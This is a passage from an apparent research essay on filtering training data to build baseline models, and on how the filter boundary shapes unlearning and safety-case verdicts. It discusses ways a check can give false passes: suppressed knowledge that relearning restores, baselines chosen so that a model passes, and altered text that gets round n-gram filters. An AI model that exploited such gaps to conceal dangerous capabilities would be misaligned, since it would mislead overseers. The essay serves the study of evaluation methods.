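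To remove these 50-token passages from the corpus, the team moved a 50-token window across the training text and deleted any window that shared an n-gram with one of the passages. They then trained a new model on the remaining text and gave it the same openings.

| Overlap length | Share of tokens withheld | Approximate number of tokens | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies only) | 0.05% | 17 million | Up to about 40% |
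| 20 | 0.62% | 210 million | Fewer than at 50 |
| 10 | 1.62% | 540 million | Fewer than at 20 |
| 5 | 30.95% | 10.4 billion | About 1% |

Models retrained without any exact copies of the passages could still complete up to about 40% of them word for word. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, that would be about 60,000 passages. The share that models could still complete after each filter was similar across model sizes.

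The strictest filter cut the figure to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 passages, but it withheld almost a third of the corpus. A 50-token passage contains 46 runs of five tokens, so about 150,000 passages contain up to 7 million such runs. Many of these are ordinary phrases that could occur in text on any subject, so a five-token rule also withholds a lot of text that doesn't copy any of the passages.

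### Near-duplicates, templates and counting

Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text close to some of the passages that the retrained models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every passage they looked up. Many came from websites that fill in a template. For example, pages on one genealogy site have the same questions about a family's origin and coat of arms, with only the surname and copyright year changed. A model trained on hundreds of these pages can complete the page for a withheld surname because it has learned the template and can copy the surname from the page's opening.

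Other passages contained their own answers. Pages from a presentation-sharing site give a title and then repeat it under the heading "Presentation transcript", so the model only has to copy it. With the stricter filters, more of the surviving passages were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue a list from XIV to XV without having trained on that list.

To check this shift, the team tested whether models trained on different data could also complete the surviving passages, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which ones only continued a pattern. By both measures, the share of predictable passages rose as the filter became stricter. The team found no case in which a model had reconstructed a passage from unrelated material.

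These results don't generalise easily to other kinds of text. The experiment started with passages a model had already memorised, and such passages are often repetitive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the exact-removal experiment with 1,000 passages and a different model, found that many of the memorised documents were software licences and other boilerplate. A withheld page from an obscure novel would probably have fewer near-duplicates, and a retrained model would be less likely to complete it.

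The retrained model's correct completions combine the effects of residual exposure, such as a page that differs from the withheld one only in its copyright year, and adjacent benign knowledge, such as knowing how to count.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a corpus can contain nearly all the information in a passage without sharing any n-gram with it. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have trained on, including an excerpt from a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In some versions they replaced tokens at short intervals with random ones, which broke up every long run of matching tokens. In others they changed the capitalisation of random letters, which changed the tokens but left the words readable. After further training on the altered versions, many models could reproduce the original. Even a model with 500 million parameters could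 do so when about half the tokens in the altered versions had been replaced.

These were deliberate attempts to defeat the rule, and the team did not get the same result with naturally occurring text. They conclude that the weakness does not come only from the choice of n, because overlap ignores other information the model receives during training. The altered versions together contain the whole passage, even though each one lacks part of it.

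### Learning "a beautiful five days" without an example

Linguists have also used filtered training data to study how people learn grammatical forms they rarely or never hear. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" usually goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a language model could learn this construction without any examples.

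They used a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child might encounter. They searched it by part of speech and found 2,448 instances of the construction, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They trained one set of models on the full corpus and another on the corpus with these instances replaced by other text, keeping the number of tokens equal. The test had 2,027 correct examples, none of them in the training data. Each came with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". A model passed an item if it rated the correct version above all four others, after an adjustment for how common the individual words were.

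Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained on no detected examples passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, and 47% is far above this stricter baseline too. Simple models that only counted sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

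A few examples missed by the search can't explain the result. In a hand-checked sample, the search found 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed was probably a typing error. The researchers also replaced 300 of the detected examples with versions in an ungrammatical word order, to imitate a leak of that size. Models trained on this corpus learned almost nothing about the ungrammatical construction and did about as well as before on the real one.

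Misra and Mahowald then also withheld related constructions, such as "a few days" and "a couple of bottles", where an article comes before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way to go", where a plural measurement takes a singular verb. When they removed 62,744 of these utterances along with the original 2,448, the models rated unseen examples of the "a beautiful five days" construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a much larger amount of random text had less effect, so the loss of data alone can't explain the drop.

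Phrases that look more similar to the target mattered less. Withholding "the beautiful five days" and other phrases with a different determiner in place of "a" made almost no additional difference. A filter based on similar wording would have started with these phrases and missed the more influential ones.

The related constructions also mattered less when the corpus still contained examples of "a beautiful five days". The effect of withholding one set of sentences therefore depended on whether the corpus still contained the other set, as in the earlier example of the three documents.

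### Many constructions, and a search for the indirect evidence

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied the same approach to many constructions. They wrote 15 filters for English Wikipedia, which each withheld between 0.01% and 18.5% of the sentences. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights doesn't appear". To choose "doesn't" over "don't", a model has to match the verb to "sketch" and ignore "lights". The remaining sentences still showed how verbs agree with their subjects and how prepositional phrases modify objects.

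Patil and colleagues deliberately wrote broad filters that would withhold some harmless sentences, to be sure that no examples of the construction remained. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they followed the rule. In the example that introduces the method, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.2% when the filter removed the construction. Across constructions, the overall effect was small for both transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network. The team concludes that the models could learn these rules from indirect evidence.

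A sentence is direct evidence for a construction if it contains the construction, and indirect evidence if it doesn't but still helps a learner infer it. Experiments on this distinction have had varying results. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), for example, found only weak generalisation, according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

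Dai and colleagues looked for the indirect evidence in the corpus that Patil and colleagues had used. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on the full corpus and used influence functions to rank its 2.4 million sentences by how much each supported the models' grammatical choices. They then excluded every sentence that the earlier filters flagged as containing the construction, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.

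To test the ranking, they removed these sentences and retrained the models from scratch. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more for all 15 constructions and all five models, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

The effect was fairly specific. Removing the indirect evidence for one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points and on others by a median of 0.3. Shared vocabulary didn't explain it, since removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences were more likely to share part of the construction's structure. For a test of whether "themselves" or "itself" fits after a long subject with its own clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray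 themselves." It shows a reflexive pronoun agreeing with its subject, though the subject has no clause of its own.

Sentences that contained the construction made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1%. For five constructions, the corpus had enough direct examples for the team to remove 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. Other direct examples remained in the corpus, so the comparison doesn't prove that indirect evidence is more important overall.

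This work is a limited guide to choosing a boundary. Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence while keeping the direct evidence, and they didn't train a model with both removed. The largest losses were mostly on constructions that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31% before any removal, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used to find the influential text, so part of the effect may be specific to those templates. The team also chose the cut-off of 60,000, and a different one would give a different set of indirect evidence.

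### Reproducible boundaries and correct ones

To reproduce an exact boundary, another team needs more than a short description of the rule. For virus genomes, it needs the version of the catalogue and any manual corrections. For overlapping passages, it needs n, the number of consecutive tokens that must match, and the software that splits text into tokens, because changing a letter's case can change the tokens. For grammar, it needs the parser, because a sentence that the parser misreads can stay in the corpus.

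The correct boundary depends on what the baseline is for. Misra and Mahowald wanted to know if a model could learn a construction without seeing it, so they had to leave "a few days" in the corpus. If they had needed a model that couldn't judge the construction, withholding the same set would have been wrong, because the model still passed 47% of the items. The table applies this distinction to the three cases.

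| What the rule withholds | Question that the baseline can answer | What else to withhold if indirect evidence counts as exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | How well can a model predict these viruses from other genomes? | Viral remains in host genomes and sequences that resemble viral ones |
| Exact copies of a passage | Would a model produce the passage without having trained on a copy? | Near-duplicates and other pages based on the same template |
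| Sentences like "a beautiful five days" | Can a model learn the construction without an example? | "A few days", "five miles is a long way" and other related forms |

Experiments can measure how much the additional material matters, but not whether it counts as exposure. A court deciding whether a company copied a novel may care only about the novel's own text, but someone trying to prevent a model from reproducing the novel also has to consider long quotations in reviews. Both could use an exact overlap rule, with different values of n.

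If all indirect evidence counts as exposure, there is no natural point at which to stop withholding data. "A few days" helps a model learn "a beautiful five days", and so does every sentence from which it learns what an adjective is.

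## How the choice of boundary changes the verdict

Indirect evidence has no natural stopping point, so every research team has to choose where to stop withholding text, and that choice affects what a comparison with the reference model appears to show. Suppose a developer claims that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge, and an evaluator compares it with a reference model that was never exposed to the withheld data. According to Yoon and colleagues, if the studied model has a capability that the reference model lacks, some influence of the withheld data remains. If the reference model has the capability too, its presence in the studied model is not a sign of failure. This rule is reliable only if the boundary used to decide what to withhold from the reference model was well chosen.

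### The filters side by side

The table compares six sets of filters. O'Brien and colleagues targeted biothreat biology, Chen and colleagues targeted weapons, and Rathi and Radford targeted medicine. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from Wikipedia, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins, and Liu and colleagues removed passages that a model had memorised.

| Target | Boundary rule | Unit | Threshold | Share withheld | What replaced it | Test of the target | Test of benign knowledge |
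|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat biology | Resemblance to papers that experts chose | Document | Two blocked terms, alone or with a classifier score of 0.0105 or 0.5 | 0.94% to 8.42% of web documents | Repeated text, plus cleared science documents in some models | WMDP biology | MMLU and common-sense tests |
| CBRN weapons | Written definition of harm | Document | Classifier score of 0.939 | Not published | Documents from a larger pool | WMDP | MMLU, mathematics, prose and code |
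| Medicine | List of topics | Token or document | Best F1, plus a sweep of other values | 3% to 50% of tokens in the sweep | For tokens, a placeholder or the original word as context only | Medical loss and exams | Biology loss and other exam subjects |
| Biology | Wikipedia topic label | Article | Highest-scoring topic | 3.7% of tokens (narrow filter) | More articles on other subjects | Loss on biology | Loss on adjoining and general subjects |
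| Viral proteins | Host listed in a catalogue | Protein | None, except similarity for the widest set | 0.11% to 4.8% of proteins | More of the other proteins | Loss and mutation tests | Loss on non-viral proteins |
| Memorised passages | Shared run of tokens | 50-token window | Run of 50, 20, 10 or 5 tokens | 0.05% to 31% of tokens | Remaining text only | Exact completion | Whether a completion only continued a pattern |

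In all six cases, filtering lowered performance on the target, but the filtered models kept some of the ability on at least one test. The numbers are otherwise hard to compare. A filter that withholds 8% of documents may withhold more or less than 8% of tokens, because scientific papers are much longer than forum posts. A rise in loss on medical articles also can't be converted into a change in WMDP score.

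The teams disagree about which knowledge is benign. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine and keep biology, while Shilov and colleagues' narrow filter removed biology and kept medicine. An article on how insulin lowers blood sugar counts as medicine for Rathi and Radford, because their list includes human physiology. If Wikipedia's classifier also labels it as medicine, the narrow biology filter keeps it. The same article would then be residual exposure if Rathi and Radford left it in, and over-removal if Shilov and colleagues took it out.

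### Two opposite errors

Suppose an ideal baseline, with a boundary that nobody disputes, would score b* on a test of the target capability. The baseline that a team actually trains scores

b = b* + r − o,

where r is the number of points it gains from target text left in its corpus, and o is the number it loses because over-removal took away ordinary knowledge of the field. If the studied model scores s, the evaluator measures a gap of

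s − b = (s − b*) − r + o.

The part in brackets is the gap that the evaluator wants to know.

A boundary that is too narrow makes r large and the measured gap too small. Suppose an unlearning treatment suppressed a model's answers but left some of the underlying target knowledge in place. The model might score 34% where the ideal baseline would score 30%. But if the actual baseline gained 4 points from target text outside the boundary, it also scores 34%, and the measured gap is zero.

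A boundary that is too wide makes o large. Suppose the studied model has no target knowledge and scores 30%, as the ideal baseline would. If withholding textbook virology lowers the actual baseline's score by 4 points, to 26%, the studied model's benign virology knowledge looks like dangerous knowledge.

The errors can also cancel out in the score. A filter that misses some laboratory manuals and withholds a lot of vaccine research may produce a baseline that gets the right score despite having the wrong knowledge. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

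A good boundary for a safeguard may be a poor one for a baseline. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to withhold too much rather than too little, which makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a released model. But it makes false alarms more likely when the same model serves as a baseline.

Tests of relearning have the same problem, and *Beyond Data Filtering* contains a real example. The model with removable weights needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model again, the same as the wide-filter baseline and 7 million more than the narrow-filter one. It therefore seems to know less biology than the narrow baseline, which never trained on biology articles, and exactly as much as the wide one. The 8% difference could be chance, but an evaluator who had trained only one baseline would have seen only one of these results.

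### One imagined model, two verdicts

In a fuller hypothetical example, a developer edits the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model to remove its biothreat knowledge, and the edited model then answers about 300 of the 868 cleaned multiple-choice questions correctly (34.5%).

One evaluator compares the edited model with a baseline trained using the blocklist in the first stage and the classifier in annealing. That baseline scored 33.99%, or 295 correct, so the edited model appears to have more knowledge than it should. Another evaluator uses a baseline trained with the blocklist in both stages, which scored 35.37%, or 307 correct. The edited model appears to have less knowledge than this baseline, which never trained on the flagged text, so it passes.

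The two baselines rank in the opposite order on the cloze questions, which hide the answer choices. If the edited model scored 25.5% on these questions, both verdicts would be reversed.

| Baseline | Multiple choice (edited model: 34.5%) | Cloze (edited model: 25.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, then classifier in annealing | Baseline 33.99%: fail | Baseline 26.77%: pass |
| Blocklist in both stages | Baseline 35.37%: pass | Baseline 24.44%: fail |

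The edited model scores only 5 questions above one baseline and 7 below the other, and gaps this small may be just noise. If exactly one of two equally good models were right on 200 of the 868 multiple-choice questions, chance alone would give the difference between their totals a standard deviation of about 14 questions, the square root of 200.

The paper also reports different scores for what appears to be the same model. In the table that separates the shortcut questions, the model trained with the blocklist in both stages scores 34.68%, or 301 correct, which would match the edited model. The example therefore shows that a verdict can depend on the baseline, but it is not evidence that either filter left more knowledge in place.

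If an evaluator decided in advance to ignore any gap under 4 points, the edited model would pass all four comparisons and these contradictions would disappear. But the unfiltered model scored only 7.6 to 9 points above these two baselines on multiple choice, so a 4-point allowance would also pass a model that had kept about half of the knowledge the test can detect.

### How replacement text changes the baseline

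Two teams could withhold the same documents and still produce different baselines, because they also have to choose what, if anything, the model trains on instead. Shilov and colleagues made this choice differently in two experiments in the same paper. In the Wikipedia experiment, they replaced the withheld text with other articles. In the experiment on English and Spanish stories, the filtered model made one pass through the remaining text, so it trained on less text than the unfiltered model.

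Repeating permitted text adds no new documents. If the web documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist withheld were of average length, the model had to go through the remaining 91.58% about 1.09 times to reach the same number of tokens. Some of the repeated text is ordinary biology, which the baseline may learn slightly better as a result. But the model also trains again on some of the target text that the filter missed.

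Chen and colleagues used a larger pool, which adds new documents, including some target documents that the filter misses. If a filter misses 200 target documents in a pool of a million, it will miss about 220 in a similar pool that is 10% larger. The new documents may also teach the model about neighbouring subjects that the original corpus covered less well.

Approved science documents have the most direct effect on knowledge near the boundary. O'Brien and colleagues added such documents when they used the looser filter in annealing, and these could include target documents that the classifier wrongly cleared. The resulting baseline scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained with the blocklist in both stages. Withholding less and adding the replacements may each account for some of that difference, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

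Rathi and Radford came closest to varying only the replacement, because loss masking and token removal can use the same labels. The token-removal model needed more than four times as much medical text to relearn the subject as the loss-masking model did. Part of that difference comes from exposure, since loss masking leaves the medical words in the input.

A cleaner experiment would train two baselines that withhold the same text. One would replace it with repeated text and the other with new science documents. If the two baselines' scores differed by as much as the studied model's score differed from either, the evaluator could not attribute the verdict to the withheld text.

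### Nested baselines and threshold curves

One remedy is to train several baselines with nested withheld sets, each containing all of the previous one, and see whether the verdict changes. The narrowest baseline is the easiest to match, so a model that shows clearly more target knowledge than that baseline has very probably kept some. Matching the widest baseline is harder, so it is good evidence that the model lacks what the filter withheld. If the model matches the narrowest baseline but not the widest, the verdict depends on where the boundary ought to lie.

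Several teams, including O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues, have trained nested baselines. Shilov and colleagues' two filtered baselines provide two standards for judging their model with removable weights. The model predicts biology worse than both baselines, so it meets either standard for removing biology. Its compute penalty on adjoining subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, falls between those of the two baselines. Whether that is too much damage depends on whether the developers intended to remove those subjects.

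A curve across many thresholds shows more detail. Ideally, it would reach a point where a stricter filter stops lowering the target score but keeps lowering the benign one. A baseline trained at that point would lose as little ordinary knowledge as possible. Chen and colleagues drew such a curve, as did Rathi and Radford, but neither curve has an obvious place to stop. In Rathi and Radford's sweep, medical loss and other losses rose together as the filter became stricter. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored so close to chance on WMDP that noise could easily hide a levelling-off.

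### Controlling for the loss of ordinary knowledge

When a filter withholds both target text and benign text from the same field, a drop in the target score could come from losing either. A comparison model that loses only benign text could separate the effects. Let T be the target documents that a filter withholds and B the benign ones it withholds by mistake. The usual baseline trains on D \ (B ∪ T), and the comparison model would train on D \ B. With the score function c from earlier,

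c(D \ B) − c(D \ (B ∪ T))

is the effect of losing the target documents when both models lack the same benign ones. The difference c(D) − c(D \ B) shows how much the over-removal contributed.

*Deep Ignorance* estimated from Llama's labels that about 30 million of the 34.5 million web documents its blocklist withheld were benign. The comparison model would be trained without those 30 million documents but with the other 4.5 million. The paper's classifier could separate the two groups, though it would misclassify some documents. Both models would also need replacement text from the same source.

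Linguists have tried simpler versions. Misra and Mahowald, and later Dai and colleagues, removed random text as a control. The 18 models that O'Brien and colleagues released include no such control, and Chen and colleagues compared filtered models only with unfiltered ones.

### Independent questions

A benchmark that helped shape a filter is poorly suited to finding what the filter misses. *Deep Ignorance* is the clearest case, but the filters for medicine and weapons also had some connection to their tests. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers using answers to WMDP and MMLU questions, then evaluated the filtered models on the same two benchmarks. Rathi and Radford used the same token-labelling method to train their filter and to trim the articles on which they measured medical loss. Their exam questions were more independent of the filter, although the exams' subjects influenced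 the list of medical topics.

Yoon and colleagues recommend held-out tasks that test a capability without reusing prompts from the forget set. They imagine a developer who has trained a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems and must now remove their influence. The edited model may fail on the original problems and still have the reasoning skill. The right test is to give it different mathematical problems and compare its results with those of a model retrained without the solutions, since that model may be able to solve some of the new problems too.

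For biothreat knowledge, the equivalent would be questions from experts who had no part in choosing the papers that defined the filter. Holding one WMDP topic back from the filter would be a partial substitute, but O'Brien and colleagues did not try this.

### Auditing what the filter let through

The most direct way to measure residual exposure is to read a sample of the remaining text, but target text is so rare that random sampling reveals little. If experts read n random documents and find no relevant ones, the share of relevant documents could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist let through about 375 million web documents. Even if experts read 3,000 of these and found none relevant, up to about 375,000 relevant documents could remain.

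Auditors could learn more by concentrating on documents the filter is likely to misclassify, such as those with exactly one blocked term or forum posts about laboratory problems. Missing a small amount of data can matter. In the bilingual story experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories.

Another approach is to take the baseline's correct answers and search the corpus for their source. Liu and colleagues did this and found near-duplicates of withheld passages. With a biology baseline, the search would help distinguish answers that the filter let through from answers that the model worked out. It wouldn't find every source, because a document can teach a method without stating the answer.

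Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report an audit of the text that their filters let through.

### Repeated training runs

Training the same baseline with several random seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. The most thorough examples are small, with ten image classifiers in Yong and colleagues' work and five language models in Dai and colleagues'. Rathi and Radford repeated their refusal training with three seeds, but this is a short stage after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report a single pretraining run for each filter.

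A few more runs can greatly narrow the range in which a new run's score is likely to fall. This range can't be estimated from a single run. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the available runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. With two runs, the range that should contain a new run's score 95% of the time extends 15.6 points either side of their average. With five runs it extends 3.0 points, and with ten, 2.4.

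Researchers can also compare whole distributions of scores, which can reveal differences that an average hides. TOFU, an unlearning benchmark that Yoon and colleagues describe, calculates how strongly each model favours the correct answer to each question, then uses a statistical test to compare the edited model's distribution with the retrained model's. The test still compares two particular models, so it can't show what a different seed would have produced.

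### Remedies that need no full training run

The obvious objection is that many full training runs would cost too much. One run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 processor-hours, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000. A much larger model would cost far more to train.

Some remedies need no new pretraining. Experts can write independent questions, and auditors can sample the remaining corpus. Anyone studying a model of similar design and size can use the nested baselines that O'Brien and colleagues have released. These baselines aren't a direct reference for a much larger model, which may have learned more from the same text.

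Relearning tests also take comparatively little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, well under 1% of the processor time for a pretraining run. These tests can also correct a misleading score. The team applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples, to the unfiltered model. The treated model then did worse than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions, so it would have passed a comparison based on scores. But after further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, it quickly regained much of its biothreat knowledge, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

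Other remedies require repeating only part of a run. Annealing accounted for 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so repeating only that stage would take about an eleventh of the computation, and ten repeats would take slightly less computation than one full run. Researchers could start from the released model that had completed the first stage with the blocklist, then vary the seed, the replacement text or the annealing filter. They would learn nothing about variation in the first stage. Starting from the unfiltered version would not work, because that model has already trained on the target text.

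Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a very large model is often infeasible, and suggest using the best available proxy, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or a version of the model saved before the relevant data entered training. Smaller models are practical for drawing threshold curves and measuring variation between seeds, but only if they can perform the target task. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the medical exams, so they could compare those models only by loss.

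A full-size control for the loss of benign text still needs its own pretraining run, and so does a new boundary for the main corpus. A developer who has money for only one extra run would learn more from a baseline with a much wider or narrower boundary than from adjusting the threshold slightly, because noise could easily hide a small effect.

### Stating the boundary in the claim

These choices matter most when a developer uses a baseline in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. In one type of safety case, the developer argues that the system is unable to do the harm in question. O'Brien and colleagues report that several earlier works treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks the internal mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. They also caution that tampering tests give only a lower bound on the worst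 case, because a better attack might succeed.

A baseline model that was never trained on the withheld data can show how much resistance to attack to expect from a model without that knowledge. Showing that the studied model lacks the dangerous capability then requires evidence that it behaves like the baseline, and separate evidence that the baseline lacks the capability. If the boundary was too narrow, attacks on the studied model cannot provide the second kind of evidence, however many are run.

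The conclusion should make this dependence clear. For the imagined model in the example, the developer could claim that it scored within 1 point of two baselines of the same size on 868 WMDP biology questions, but not that it knows no more about biological weapons than a model that never learned about them. The developer would add that, in the first stage, neither baseline trained on web documents containing two or more of 6,178 listed terms, and that both repeated some permitted text to reach the full training length. In annealing, one baseline trained on documents that a classifier had cleared even though they contained such terms. Each baseline came from a single run. A reader could then tell that the result doesn't cover laboratory skill, or knowledge from documents that the filters let through.
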